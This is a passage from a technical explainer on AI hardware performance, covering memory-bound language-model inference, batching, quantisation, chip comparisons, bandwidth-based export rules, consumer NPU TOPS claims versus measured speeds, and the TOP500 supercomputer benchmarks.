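Each user also has a KV cache, which stores the conversation so far, and the chip has to read all of it for each token it generates. Finn uses the example of a model with 70 billion 8-bit weights running on two H100s. Each token of context takes about 164 kilobytes, so a conversation that averages 1,536 tokens takes about a quarter of a gigabyte. The row for 64 users below is Finn's calculation. The other rows apply the same method, and all the rows are best cases.

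| Users | Read per step | Tokens per second, each user | Tokens per second, all users | Share of peak arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.6 GB | 96 | 96 | 0.3% |
| 8 | 71.3 GB | 94 | 750 | 3% |
| 64 | 85.4 GB | 78 | 5,020 | 18% |
| 256 | 133.7 GB | 50 | 12,800 | 45% |

Going from one user to 64 reduces each user's speed by a fifth but multiplies total throughput by 52. A provider's figure for total throughput can therefore be a hundred times the speed one user gets from the same machine, so a comparison has to use the same measure for every machine.

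Batching has limits. The two chips in this example run out of memory at about 360 users. Even with more memory, adding users would not make the task compute-bound, because each user brings a context that the others can't share. At 1,536 tokens per user, the intensity levels off at about 570 operations per byte, just under the balance point of 591, and it levels off lower with longer conversations. Patel and Singh write that the part of the work that reads the context stays memory-bound "regardless of batch size".

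Long conversations also slow down the output for a single user. At 128,000 tokens, this model's context takes up about 21 gigabytes when stored at 8 bits per value, which lowers the maximum speed on two H100s from 96 tokens a second to 74.

### Reading the prompt

The chip processes a prompt in one pass, so it uses each weight 1,024 times for a 1,024-token prompt. With 8-bit weights, that gives an intensity of about 2,000 operations per byte, well above the H100's balance point, so arithmetic sets the speed. Finn gets 37 milliseconds for this prompt on two H100s, while fetching the weights alone would take only about 10. A reply of the same length takes 13 seconds when 64 users share the chips.

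The limit changes from memory to arithmetic at about 295 tokens per pass, which is half the balance point because each token contributes two operations per byte. The number is the same in 16 bits, where both the balance point and the operations per byte are halved. A much shorter prompt is also limited by memory, so a 50-token prompt takes nearly as long as a 250-token one.

Reading prompts leaves memory idle and writing replies leaves arithmetic units idle, so current software does both in the same pass. With 64 replies in progress, each pass can also process about 230 tokens of another user's prompt before arithmetic becomes the limit. Finn's estimate assumes these tokens don't slow the replies, but Finn notes that they add memory traffic, so in practice they do somewhat.

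### Mixture-of-experts models and 4-bit weights

For a mixture-of-experts model, the ceiling depends on the weights used for each token, which for Mixtral 8×7B are 12.9 billion out of 46.7 billion. With 8-bit weights on an H100, one user could get up to 260 tokens a second. A common mistake is to divide the bandwidth by the model's full size, which gives 72. All 46.7 gigabytes must still fit in memory.

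Batching works less well on mixture-of-experts models because different tokens need different weights. Each layer of Mixtral has eight groups of weights, called experts, and sends each token to two of them. If the choice were random, eight users' tokens would together use about 90% of the experts in each layer, so the chip would have to read about 42 gigabytes per step. The eight users would get about 635 tokens a second in total, only 2.4 times as many as one user alone. A large service with hundreds of users per step does better because each expert then processes many tokens.

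Storing weights in 4 bits instead of 8 halves the bytes per token and doubles the ceiling, to about 96 tokens a second for the 70-billion-weight model on an H100. This works even if the chip can't calculate in 4 bits, because software can convert each weight to a longer format after fetching it. The advertised speed doesn't reflect this gain. Nvidia's L40S, a data-centre GPU, has the same peak in INT4 as in INT8, but it would still generate text up to twice as fast from 4-bit weights. It would read long prompts no faster, because that speed depends on arithmetic. Patel and Singh report that methods for shortening only the weights to three or four bits lose little accuracy, but that shortening the numbers that flow between layers is considerably harder.

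### Training

Training rarely runs into the memory limit, because each step covers thousands of tokens. Finn's formula for the intensity of one matrix multiplication shows by how much:

intensity = 2 × T × D × F ÷ (bytes per number × (T × D + D × F + T × F))

T is the number of tokens in the pass, D is the length of the list that represents each token going in, and F is its length coming out. The three products in the brackets are the inputs, the weights and the results. With few tokens, the weights make up most of the data moved, and the formula simplifies to the two operations per weight used above. Some layers in a 70-billion-weight model have D and F both equal to 8,192. In a training step on 32,768 tokens in 16 bits, such a layer has an intensity of about 3,600 operations per byte, 12 times the H100's balance point. Adding more tokens would hardly raise the intensity, because inputs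 and results already take up most of the bandwidth.

Peak arithmetic speed is therefore a reasonable first measure for comparing training chips, if they use the same number format. Large training runs are also limited by communication, because they spread the work over many chips that have to exchange results. Reading long documents is compute-bound for the same reason as training. Many image networks are too, because they apply each weight at many points in a picture.

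### Two chips whose order reverses

Comparing only TOPS can mislead a buyer, as the A100 and the L40S show. Nvidia (2021) lists the 40-gigabyte A100 at 624 dense INT8 TOPS and 1,555 gigabytes a second of memory bandwidth. Nvidia's datasheet for the newer L40S lists 733 TOPS and 864 gigabytes a second. The L40S therefore has 17% more arithmetic throughput but little more than half the memory bandwidth.

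1. Take the dense speed in the format the task will use, and the bandwidth of the exact version of the chip. The 80-gigabyte A100 reaches up to 2,039 gigabytes a second, so the version matters.
2. Divide speed by bandwidth. The balance points are 401 operations per byte for the A100 and 848 for the L40S.
3. Estimate the task's intensity. For a language model in 8 bits it is about twice the number of tokens per pass.
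4. If the intensity is below both balance points, compare bandwidths. If it is above both, compare peak speeds. In between, work out each chip's attainable speed from the roofline formula.

The table applies this to Llama 3 8B in 8 bits, with one user and no allowance for overheads.

| | A100 (40 GB) | L40S |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a 2,000-token prompt | 51 milliseconds | 44 milliseconds |
| Generating the reply | 194 tokens per second | 108 tokens per second |
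| Prompt and 500-token reply | 2.6 seconds | 4.7 seconds |

The L40S processes the prompt 7 milliseconds faster than the A100 but takes two seconds longer to generate the reply. It is the faster chip above about 361 tokens per pass, the point at which both chips could do 624 trillion operations a second. On these figures, the L40S suits a company that uses the model to sort long documents, with a one-word answer for each, while the A100 suits one that runs a chatbot for a few users.

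Nvidia's datasheet for the L40S illustrates the chip's speed on language models with the delay before the first token of a reply. The chip spends almost all of that delay reading the prompt, the part of the job that suits it best. The figure is legitimate, but it is a poor guide to how quickly the rest of the reply will follow.

### Measurements across chips

Golden, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared eight AI platforms in *The xPU-athalon*, including several designed to avoid the memory limit. Cerebras builds a processor the size of a whole silicon wafer, and Groq's chips keep the model entirely in SRAM, which is fast memory on the chip itself, instead of in separate memory chips. One test timed Llama 3.1 8B with few simultaneous requests. The peak speeds and memory figures below come from their paper.

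| Platform | Peak, teraFLOP/s | Bandwidth, terabytes per second | Memory, gigabytes | Time per token (H100 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 | 3.35 | 80 | 100 |
| SambaNova SN-40 | 638 | 2.0 | 64 | 48.6 |
| Groq | 188 | 80 | 0.23 | 30.0 |
| Cerebras CS-3 | 125,000 | 21,000 | 44 | 22.9 |

Groq's chip has less than a tenth of the H100's listed peak arithmetic speed, yet the Groq system produced tokens 3.3 times as fast. Golden and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to memory bandwidth. That is plausible, because an H100 serving one user leaves nearly all its arithmetic units idle, so more of them could not have helped.

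However, this does not compare single chips. A Groq chip can hold only 0.23 gigabytes, so the model needs at least 35 of them even in 8 bits. Golden and colleagues tested Groq and SambaNova through the companies' online services, where the companies decide how many chips work on a request. The use of several chips probably also explains the SambaNova result, since a single SN-40 has less bandwidth than an H100 and should have been slower. The peak speeds are also in different formats, with 1,979 being the H100's 8-bit speed and 188 Groq's 16-bit speed.

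The Cerebras result shows that the roofline is only an upper limit. The CS-3 has 63 times the H100's peak and about 6,300 times its memory bandwidth but was only 4.4 times as fast. Once memory no longer limits a chip's speed, other delays do. One likely cause is that Cerebras places successive layers in different areas of the wafer and passes each token from one to the next, so with a single user most of the wafer is idle at any moment.

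Software also affected the results. Turning off current optimisations made the H100 up to 2.14 times slower per token, more than the gap between some of the chips people compare. But six months of updates to Groq's software, covering 13 versions, made no significant difference to its speed.

The best platform also changed with the number of simultaneous requests. Golden and colleagues calculated which platforms best combined low delay with low energy per token for a 70-billion-weight model with 128,000 tokens of context. Cerebras led with few requests. With more, the H100, AMD's MI300, SambaNova's chip and Google's TPU joined the leaders, and Cerebras dropped out. Groq's chips were among the best for generating text only if moving data between chips took no time. The researchers modelled the hardware because they could not vary the number of requests on every machine.

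### Bandwidth in export rules

Memory bandwidth now affects which AI chips may go to China. Under the January 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security presumes it will refuse a licence for any chip with a total processing performance of at least 21,000 or a "total DRAM bandwidth" of at least 6,500 gigabytes a second. It reviews applications for chips below both limits case by case. The exporter must also meet other conditions, and an independent laboratory in the United States must confirm the chip's specifications, including its bandwidth, before shipment.

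A chip with a memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes a second can generate at most about 93 tokens a second for one user of a 70-billion-weight model in 8 bits, nearly twice the H100's limit. The rule names Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as chips that qualify. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* lists the MI325X at 20,800 on processing performance and 6 terabytes a second, close to both of the rule's limits, while the H200 is well within them.

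Most AI processors hold a model's weights in DRAM, a type of memory on separate chips. The bureau counts all of a processor's traffic with DRAM chips, whether they sit inside or outside its package, except traffic over links already counted as interconnect bandwidth. It does not count on-chip SRAM, so a Groq chip, with 80 terabytes a second of SRAM bandwidth and no DRAM, would score zero. Only the limit on processing performance affects chips of that design, although they can be among the fastest at generating text.

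The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2024) had already placed export controls on certain high-bandwidth memory, the stacked DRAM that sits beside the processor in chips like the H100.

The threshold in the November 2026 rule on remote access is based on processing performance and not on memory bandwidth, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), so the rule treats 758 H200s the same as 758 H100s. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) says the aim is to prevent those companies from training advanced models on American chips. A threshold based on arithmetic suits that aim, because training is mostly limited by arithmetic speed. It is a looser limit on running models, because 758 H200s have 43% more memory bandwidth than 758 H100s and could generate text up to 43% faster when memory sets the speed.

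## Consumer neural processors: from advertised TOPS to measured speed

Makers advertise the NPUs in new laptops at 50 to 85 TOPS. In independent tests, NPUs and similar chips ran at about 1% to 16% of their advertised speed. This gap doesn't show that the advertised figures are false, because a TOPS figure is a maximum that the maker calculates from the chip's design.

### How makers calculate TOPS

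Qualcomm's *A guide to AI TOPS and NPU performance metrics* gives the formula:

TOPS = 2 × number of multiply-add units × clock frequency ÷ 1 trillion

The 2 is there because each unit does one multiply-add, which counts as two operations, in every tick of the chip's clock. An NPU with 16,384 units and a clock of 1.4 billion ticks a second (1.4 GHz) would have a rating of 2 × 16,384 × 1.4 billion, or 45.9 TOPS. These numbers are invented, but the result is close to the rating of many laptops.

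The calculation assumes that every unit has two new numbers to multiply at every tick. It doesn't involve running a neural network, so it doesn't show whether memory can deliver the numbers that fast or whether the software can keep all 16,384 units busy.

The formula also includes clock speed, and Qualcomm says that makers generally use the maximum. A faster clock produces more heat, so a thin device may have to lower it after a while. At 1 GHz the same NPU would peak at 32.8 TOPS.

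### The figures for 2026

Microsoft made TOPS a selling point in 2024 by setting a minimum for Copilot+ PCs, the laptops that can use certain Windows AI features. According to Engadget's *What does an NPU do*, these PCs need an NPU of at least 40 TOPS, 16 gigabytes of memory and 256 gigabytes of storage. The invented NPU would reach 40 TOPS at 1.4 GHz but not at 1 GHz.

Microsoft requires the 40 TOPS to come from the NPU alone. The 190 TOPS of a laptop's Nvidia RTX 4050 graphics chip don't count towards it, according to Engadget. Makers sometimes add up the speeds of all the processors in a chip. Gerstl's *Decoding AI Inferencing Hardware Performance* describes an Intel processor in the "100 TOPS class", of which the GPU contributes 77, the NPU 13 and the CPU 9. Its NPU has less than a third of the speed that Microsoft requires.

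The table lists advertised NPU speeds. The laptop figures come from Qualcomm (2025), Engadget, FutureFive's *AMD pitches AI laptops with dedicated processing power* (2026) and Digital Trends' *MediaTek announces its Qualcomm X Plus rival with 55 TOPS*. The phone figures come from Patel and Singh and from Droid Life's *Qualcomm's New Chips Include Snapdragon 8 Elite Extreme Gen 6* (2026).

| Processor | Device | Advertised NPU speed | Number format |
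|---|---|---|---|
| Qualcomm Snapdragon X2 Elite | laptops | 80 TOPS (Engadget: up to 85) | INT8 |
| AMD Ryzen AI, latest line | laptops | up to 60 TOPS | probably INT8 |
| MediaTek Dimensity CX C10 Max | laptops | 55 TOPS | probably INT8 |
| Intel Core Ultra Series 3 | laptops | 50 TOPS | probably INT8 |
| Apple M6 | Macs | "up to 2x" earlier chips | no TOPS figure |
| Apple A18 Pro (2024) | phones | 35 TOPS | probably INT8 |
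| Qualcomm Snapdragon 8 Elite Extreme Gen 6 | phones | 35% faster than before | no TOPS figure |

The number format for Qualcomm's laptop chip comes from a copy of the company's product brief on Manuals.plus, *Snapdragon X2 Elite Extreme & Snapdragon X2 Elite*. The other formats are given as "probably" INT8 because Qualcomm states that INT8 is the industry standard for TOPS.

That convention is weaker for GPUs. *RTX 5080 1,334 TOPS, NPU보다 24배지만 정밀도 각주 없어 비교 어렵다* (송, 2026), an article on the Korean news site Wikitree, compares AMD's 55-TOPS Halo NPU with Nvidia's laptop RTX 5080, listed at 1,334 "AI TOPS". The GPU looks 24 times as fast, but Nvidia's figure has no footnote giving the number format. If Nvidia used 4-bit numbers or counted operations skipped because they involve zeros, the like-for-like ratio would be about 12. If it did both, the ratio would be about 6.

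### Gains between generations

A change of number format can make a new chip look faster than the one it replaces. Hailo, an Israeli company, sells small AI accelerators for cameras and industrial computers. *NPU Hardware Evaluation v1.0* (Baltieri and Peruzzi, 2026) lists the Hailo-8 at 26 TOPS and the newer Hailo-10H at 40, an apparent gain of 54%. But the first figure is for INT8 and the second is for INT4. In INT8 the newer chip reaches 20 TOPS, 23% less than the older one.

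The Hailo-10H's TOPS figure does not show that it runs language models better than the Hailo-8. It may still be the better chip for them, because it can use 8 gigabytes of separate memory, while the Hailo-8 has only the memory on the chip itself.

Apple (2026) describes the M6 as having a "Dual 16-core Neural Engine", and MacRumors (2026) reports up to twice the peak compute of previous generations. The doubling evidently comes from having two engines, so a program that can use only one would gain much less. Apple says its system frameworks can use both at once automatically.

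Percentages are even harder to check. The 35% gain Qualcomm advertises for its top phone chip could refer to peak speed or to a test result, and it can't be converted to TOPS without a starting figure. Qualcomm advertises a 14% gain for the cheaper Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 6, but the two percentages show the chips' relative speed only if both are compared with the same earlier chip.

### What testers measured

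Baltieri and Peruzzi of Covision Lab in Italy ran 12 image-recognition networks on several accelerators. One of the networks, ResNet-50, needs about 8.23 billion operations per image, according to *Pagoda* (Prashanthi, Sahoo and colleagues, 2025). Multiplying that by the number of images a chip processed per second gives the useful operations it performed per second. Two of the chips below are Qualcomm processors for embedded devices, and the third is an accelerator card from the Dutch company Axelera.

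| Chip | Advertised INT8 TOPS | ResNet-50 images per second | Useful TOPS | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualcomm QCS6490 | 12 | 238 | 2.0 | 16% |
| Qualcomm QCS8550 | 48 | 690 | 5.7 | 12% |
| Axelera Metis | 214 | 516 | 4.2 | 2% |

The Axelera chip has more than four times the advertised TOPS of the QCS8550 but processed a quarter fewer images. Of the two Qualcomm chips, the one with more TOPS was faster, though not in proportion. The QCS8550 has four times the TOPS of the other chip and processed between 1.9 and 3.2 times as many images per second, depending on the network.

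On six of the 11 networks that both Qualcomm chips could run, the QCS8550 took longer to process a single image than the chip with a quarter of its TOPS. The throughput figures are higher than these delays allow if the chip handles one image at a time, as Baltieri and Peruzzi say it does. The throughput tests may have overlapped the processing of several images.

Baltieri and Peruzzi had not yet tested Intel's and AMD's laptop NPUs. The best-known measurement of a laptop NPU is an older one by the developer Pete Warden, who bought several of Microsoft's Surface Pro tablets to run a translation app on their Qualcomm NPUs (Warden, 2024). Qualcomm advertised these NPUs at 45 TOPS. The NPU was usually slower than the CPU, so Warden wrote a benchmark that multiplies two large matrices and published the code. The NPU reached 573 billion operations a second, under 1.3% of the advertised figure.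 Warden considers 10% a good result for AI hardware.

Warden suspected the software. A reader blamed memory, arguing that a machine with one or two memory channels can't supply such an NPU with data fast enough. For large matrices, this is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices of 8-bit numbers takes about 667 operations per byte, so 573 billion operations a second would need less than 1 gigabyte a second from memory, and laptops have about a hundred times that.

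The benchmark may also have been inefficient. It reached only 2.16 trillion operations a second on a laptop with an Nvidia RTX 4080, although even the smaller RTX 4050 is rated at more than 190 TOPS. Warden's result is therefore good evidence that a developer following the documentation in 2024 could get very little from the NPU, but weak evidence of what the hardware could do with better software. Qualcomm did not reply on Warden's page.

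Prashanthi and colleagues at the Indian Institute of Science looked for the cause of the gap on Nvidia's Jetson AGX Orin, a small computer for robots and cameras. It does its AI work on a GPU, but the GPU and CPU share one memory, as in a phone. Nvidia advertises 275 TOPS for sparse INT8 arithmetic. The main tests used FP32 arithmetic, for which the researchers put the theoretical peak at about 42 teraFLOP/s, though they concede this may be too high. A test program that did only matrix multiplications reached 14.7 teraFLOP/s.

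They then ran five networks: two that classify images, one that finds objects in them, and two that process text. The board had a measured peak of 14.7 teraFLOP/s and memory bandwidth of 164 gigabytes a second, so its balance point was 89 operations per byte. The networks performed only 0.67 to 30 operations per byte, so memory bandwidth limited all five. The fastest, a text model called BERT, reached 1.28 teraFLOP/s, less than 10% of the measured peak. Processing more inputs at a time raised its speed only to 1.32 teraFLOP/s.

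Memory explains only part of that shortfall. At BERT's intensity, the board's bandwidth would have allowed about 5 teraFLOP/s, four times what the model achieved. MobileNet, a network designed for phones, reached 0.025 teraFLOP/s when memory would have allowed about 0.55. Prashanthi and colleagues attribute the rest to details such as how the software groups its memory requests. Elsewhere in the paper, they give 2.54 teraFLOP/s for ResNet-50, which conflicts with BERT being the fastest. If that figure is right, the best network reached 17% of the peak instead of 9%.

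### Why the speed falls short

**Shared memory.** An NPU in a phone or laptop shares memory with the CPU and graphics, at a small fraction of a data-centre chip's bandwidth. Baltieri and Peruzzi list AMD's 50-TOPS Ryzen AI 300 NPU with up to 120 gigabytes a second. Llama 3 8B occupies 4 gigabytes in 4 bits, all of which must be read for each token, so such a laptop can generate at most 30 tokens a second. That takes 0.48 trillion operations a second, about 1% of 50 TOPS, so an 80-TOPS NPU with the same memory would be no faster. The M6 has up to 170 gigabytes a second, according to MacRumors, which allows at most 42 tokens a second.

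This may explain a complaint on Microsoft Learn, Microsoft's support site, that a Surface Pro's NPU ran Llama 3.2 3B no faster than its CPU. One person's test with one prompt is weak evidence, but the result is unsurprising if the same memory limited the speed of both processors.

**Unsupported operations.** An NPU can run only the types of calculation that its maker's software supports. In Baltieri and Peruzzi's tests, the Hailo-8 could not run four of the 12 networks and the Axelera chip could not run six. 송 explains that on a laptop, the unsupported steps move to the CPU or GPU. Even if only a tenth of the work moves to a processor 20 times slower, the job takes 0.9 + 0.1 × 20 = 2.9 times as long.

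**Software around the network.** The device also has to load and resize an image before the NPU processes it, and turn the output into an answer afterwards. Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Vendor-Guided Optimizations on Edge NPUs*, tested four small NPUs on three image tasks, with 5,000 images for each. They first applied each maker's recommended settings to the network alone, then used the maker's software for the whole job. The second step reduced the time from image file to answer by a further 10% to 71%. Accuracy was lower than with a plain conversion of the model in eight of the 12 combinations of chip and task. The speed ranking of three NPUs attached to the same computer also changed on ResNet-50 when the timing covered the whole job instead of the NPU alone.

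Prashanthi and colleagues ran the Jetson's fan at maximum and fixed its clock speeds to keep overheating from distorting the results. The board processed a batch of 32 BERT inputs in 1.9 seconds at 62 watts and 16.7 seconds at about 16 watts, so cutting the power to about a quarter made it nearly nine times slower. A phone has no fan and can't dissipate even 16 watts for long, so a short test of a cold phone overstates the speed its owner will get in a long session.

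### Language models on a phone and a laptop

Chen, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Inference performance evaluation for LLMs on edge devices*, timed a language model with 7 billion weights on the CPUs and GPUs of consumer devices, but not on their NPUs. The table compares the GPUs of a Xiaomi Redmi Note 12 Turbo phone and a 2022 MacBook Air, both running the model at 4-bit precision.

| | Phone | Laptop | Laptop's advantage |
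|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed (FP32) | 1.78 teraFLOP/s | 3.6 teraFLOP/s | 2.0 times |
| Measured matrix multiplication | 0.147 teraFLOP/s | 1.297 teraFLOP/s | 8.8 times |
| Delay before the first token | 80 seconds | 8.1 seconds | 9.9 times |
| Speed of the reply | 5.75 tokens per second | 19.7 tokens per second | 3.4 times |

The specifications wrongly imply that the laptop is twice as fast as the phone at both starting and generating a reply. The delay before the first token roughly follows the measured speed of matrix multiplication, while the speed of the reply follows memory bandwidth more closely. Generating each token requires reading the whole model from memory. At 26 gigabytes a second, the phone could read the 3.5-gigabyte model at most 7.4 times a second, and it generated 5.75 tokens a second.

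The paper lists the laptop's memory bandwidth as 50 gigabytes a second, but generating 19.7 tokens a second from a 3.5-gigabyte model takes at least 69, so the listed figure must be too low. On the phone, the model predicted text much worse on the GPU than on the CPU, with a perplexity of 54 compared with 4.5 (lower is better). The GPU software was probably faulty, so the phone's reliable speed was the CPU's 4 tokens a second.

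### The case for TOPS, and better measures

Makers have reasonable arguments for TOPS. Anyone who knows a chip's design can calculate the same figure from a public formula, while benchmark results can change with software updates. Gerstl, a product manager at the computer-module maker congatec, calls TOPS "a great ballpark figure" for chips of similar design. The results for the two Qualcomm chips support this, and the Axelera result shows why the comparison should be limited to similar designs.

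Arithmetic speed also matters for reading prompts. Notebookcheck reports Qualcomm's claim that an AI agent with 14 billion weights and 1,024 tokens of context would need up to 143 TOPS. Qualcomm probably reasoned that reading those tokens takes 2 × 14 billion × 1,024, or 28.7 trillion operations, which 143 TOPS would finish in a fifth of a second if every unit were busy. At the 12% measured on the QCS8550, reading them would take 1.7 seconds.

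The best argument for NPUs is their low power consumption. In PC Gamer's *Qualcomm's CEO on AI performance in laptops*, Cristiano Amon says that people who talk about TOPS "also need to talk about watts". Engadget estimates that an NPU uses about 2 watts for work that takes a laptop's separate graphics chip well over 100. Power consumption is a better basis for comparison than speed for background blur in a video call, which runs for an hour and needs only to keep up with the camera. Engadget also found that few programs use the NPU, so many owners would notice no difference between 50 TOPS and 80.

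Qualcomm accepts in its guide that a high TOPS number "does not guarantee optimal AI performance" and recommends Procyon AI, which times six models at several precisions. Geekbench AI, which congatec uses, gives separate results for INT8, FP16 and FP32. MLPerf Client, from the industry consortium MLCommons, tests language models on a PC, timing both the first token and the rest of the reply.

Without such a benchmark, a tokens-per-second figure for a named model should come with the bits per weight, the prompt length, and whether the NPU, GPU or CPU ran the model. A result after ten minutes of continuous use is more useful than one from the first few seconds.

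### A phone against a 1997 supercomputer

The Daily Star equates a 2-teraflop phone with ASCI Red, which scored 1.068 teraFLOP/s in FP64 on the June 1997 TOP500 list. Later upgrades took ASCI Red above 2 teraFLOP/s, but the first score is more favourable to the phone. The Xiaomi phone, with its peak of 1.78 teraFLOP/s, can stand in for the newspaper's unnamed one.

1. Put both machines in the same format. The phone's peak is in FP32, and doubling the length of the numbers at least halves the speed, so its FP64 peak is 0.89 teraFLOP/s at most. If its GPU has no FP64 circuits, the true figure is far lower.
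2. Replace the phone's peak with a measured speed, since ASCI Red's score is a measurement. Chen and colleagues got 8% of the peak from the phone's GPU. Better software might do more, so the MacBook's 36% serves as an optimistic alternative.

| Comparison | Phone, teraFLOP/s | ASCI Red, teraFLOP/s | Faster machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone's FP32 peak | 1.78 | 1.07 | phone, 1.7 times |
| Phone's FP64 peak, at most | 0.89 | 1.07 | ASCI Red, 1.2 times |
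| 36% of that peak | 0.32 | 1.07 | ASCI Red, 3.3 times |
| 8% of that peak | 0.07 | 1.07 | ASCI Red, 14.5 times |

For a neural network in 8 bits, the result reverses. An iPhone with an A18 Pro has an advertised 35 TOPS, and if it reached the same 12% utilisation as the QCS8550, it would do about 4 trillion useful operations a second. ASCI Red could have run the same network on its FP64 circuits, which can multiply 8-bit numbers exactly but no faster than 64-bit ones. Even at its full benchmark speed, it would have run the network at about a quarter of the phone's speed.

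The newspaper's claim is too broad. A recent phone can probably run a small neural network several times faster than ASCI Red could in 1997, but it would be several times slower at solving equations in 64-bit arithmetic, the test that put ASCI Red on the list. The factor of four is an estimate because it relies on the 12% figure from a different chip, and a timed test on the phone could easily change it.

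## Supercomputers: what the TOP500 benchmarks measure

The TOP500, which its organisers have published twice a year since 1993, ranks supercomputers by their speed on High Performance Linpack (HPL). ASCI Red's 1.068 teraFLOP/s in 1997 and LineShine's 2.198 exaFLOP/s in 2026 are both HPL results. The organisers also rank machines on two other tests, HPCG and HPL-MxP, which can reverse the order. On the November 2026 list, LineShine is 22% faster than El Capitan on HPL but less than half as fast on HPL-MxP.

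All three benchmarks measure how long a machine takes to solve a system of linear equations. In HPL, almost every coefficient in the equations is non-zero, and the machine does all the arithmetic in FP64. In HPCG, nearly all the coefficients are zero. HPL-MxP uses the same kind of equations as HPL but allows shorter formats for most of the arithmetic.

| Machine | Peak, FP64 (exaFLOP/s) | HPL (exaFLOP/s) | HPCG (petaFLOP/s) | HPL-MxP (exaFLOP/s) |
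|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine, China | 2.736 | 2.198 | 22.00 | 7.92 |
| El Capitan, United States | 2.821 | 1.809 | 17.41 | 16.7 |
| Frontier, United States | 2.056 | 1.353 | 14.05 | 11.4 |
| Aurora, United States | 1.980 | 1.012 | 5.61 | 11.6 |

The peaks come from TOP500 (2026) and the scores from TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). Both date from June, but none of the top ten machines had improved its performance by November, according to ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026).

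### HPL: dense equations in FP64

Take the equations 2x + 3y = 13 and 4x + 9y = 35. Subtracting twice the first from the second removes x and leaves 3y = 9, so y is 3 and x is 2. HPL does the same with millions of unknowns:

1. The team running the test chooses the number of equations, n, and the program fills a grid of n by n coefficients with random FP64 numbers.
2. The machine eliminates the unknowns. Removing one unknown from k equations changes about k × k coefficients, and each change takes a multiplication and a subtraction. Adding up 2k² for every k from n down to 1 gives about ⅔n³ operations. Mathematicians call this step LU factorisation.
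3. The machine works out the unknowns from the last to the first, which takes about 2n² operations.
4. The program puts the answer back into the equations and rejects the run if the error is too large.
5. The score is the standard operation count, ⅔n³ + 1.5n², divided by the time.

Meuer, Strohmaier and colleagues (2026), who compile the list, give the size of each run. LineShine solved 37,647,359 equations, which takes 3.56 × 10^22 operations, or about four and a half hours at 2.198 exaFLOP/s. The same calculation for JUPITER Booster, the German machine in fifth place, gives 2 hours 7 minutes, which matches the running time Lockwood (2025) reports in *SC'25 recap*. The HPL score is therefore an average over hours, although Scientific American's *China's LineShine supercomputer tops global rankings* describes the benchmark as doing as many calculations as possible in a single second.

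Teams usually choose the largest n that fits in memory, because a larger grid needs more arithmetic per byte. LineShine's grid took up 11.3 petabytes. *CerebroSim* (2026), a paper about simulating a brain on LineShine, lists 22,680 nodes with 576 gigabytes each, so the grid filled about 87% of the memory.

Nearly all the work in HPL is matrix multiplication, which keeps the arithmetic units busy and let LineShine reach 80% of its peak. El Capitan reached only 64% of its peak, which is 3% higher than LineShine's, so LineShine was faster on HPL.

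A percentage of peak also depends on how the peak is defined. *Aurora* (2025), which describes the machine at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, reports 78.84% efficiency for its HPL run, while TOP500's figures give 51%. The run used 9,234 nodes, about 87% of the machine, and the paper divides the result by an expected peak for those nodes, which works out at 1.28 exaFLOP/s. TOP500 uses a peak of 1.98 exaFLOP/s, calculated from the advertised clock rate.

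### HPCG: sparse equations

In a simulation of heat moving through a block of metal, the temperature at each point depends directly only on the points next to it. The equation for each point therefore has a few non-zero coefficients and a huge number of zeros. Such equations are called sparse, and HPCG (High-Performance Conjugate Gradient) uses a standard set of them. Each has at most 27 non-zero coefficients, one for the point itself and 26 for its neighbours in three dimensions. With a billion points, a full table of coefficients would have 10^18 entries, but the program stores only about 27 billion.

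Elimination would fill in many of the zeros, so HPCG uses the conjugate gradient method instead. The machine starts with a guess, measures how far it is from satisfying the equations, corrects it, and repeats. In each round it multiplies the coefficients by a list of numbers. It uses each coefficient for one multiplication and one addition, then has to fetch the next.

This is the same pattern as a chatbot writing a reply for one user, and the roofline formula shows how much it limits speed. A coefficient typically takes up 12 bytes, 8 for the FP64 number and 4 to record its position. Each one is used in a multiplication and an addition, so the machine does one operation for every 6 bytes it fetches. Each LineShine processor can do 60.3 trillion operations a second, but it can read only about 4 terabytes a second from its fastest memory. That limits it to 0.67 trillion operations a second,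 or 1.1% of its peak. For all 45,360 processors, the limit is about 30 petaFLOP/s, and LineShine scored 22.00 petaFLOP/s, nearly three-quarters of that.

An HPCG score of 1% of the HPL score is therefore normal. Frontier's is also about 1%, and El Capitan's is slightly less. The Japanese machine Fugaku, which dates from 2020, is only ninth on HPL but third on HPCG, with 16.00 petaFLOP/s, or 3.6% of its HPL score. Its memory is evidently fast for the amount of arithmetic it can do.

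TOP500 describes HPCG as closer to real applications than HPL. This is true of many simulations, but some scientific programs multiply large dense matrices and run much closer to the machine's HPL speed. HPL is best read as a high estimate and HPCG as a low one, with most programs somewhere between them.

### HPL-MxP: a fast rough answer, then corrections

HPL-MxP, where MxP stands for mixed precision, relies on the fact that a machine can correct a rough answer with little computation. Suppose a machine is solving 7x = 10 and can store 1/7 only to two digits, as 0.14. Its first answer is 10 × 0.14, or 1.4. Multiplying 1.4 by 7 in exact arithmetic gives 9.8, which is 0.2 short of 10. Multiplying that 0.2 by 0.14 gives a correction of 0.028, which brings the answer to 1.428. Another round gives 1.42856, and the true value is 1.428571 to six decimal places. Each round makes the error 50 times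 smaller, although the machine still uses 0.14 for 1/7.

In the benchmark, the factorised grid plays the part of the 0.14. Dongarra and Luszczek (2025), in *HPL-MxP Benchmark*, set out the rules:

1. The machine factorises the grid in a short format, usually FP16 for most of the work and FP32 for the more delicate parts. This takes about ⅔n³ operations, as in HPL.
2. It uses the result to calculate a rough solution.
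3. It refines the solution in FP64, normally with a method called GMRES, which copes better with difficult equations than the simple correction above. A run that needs more than 50 rounds is invalid.
4. The final answer has to pass the same accuracy test as in HPL.
5. The score is HPL's standard operation count divided by the total time, including the refinement.

The refinement needs little arithmetic, only a few times n² operations per round. Dongarra and Luszczek warn that it can still take a while, because all the nodes must keep exchanging results.

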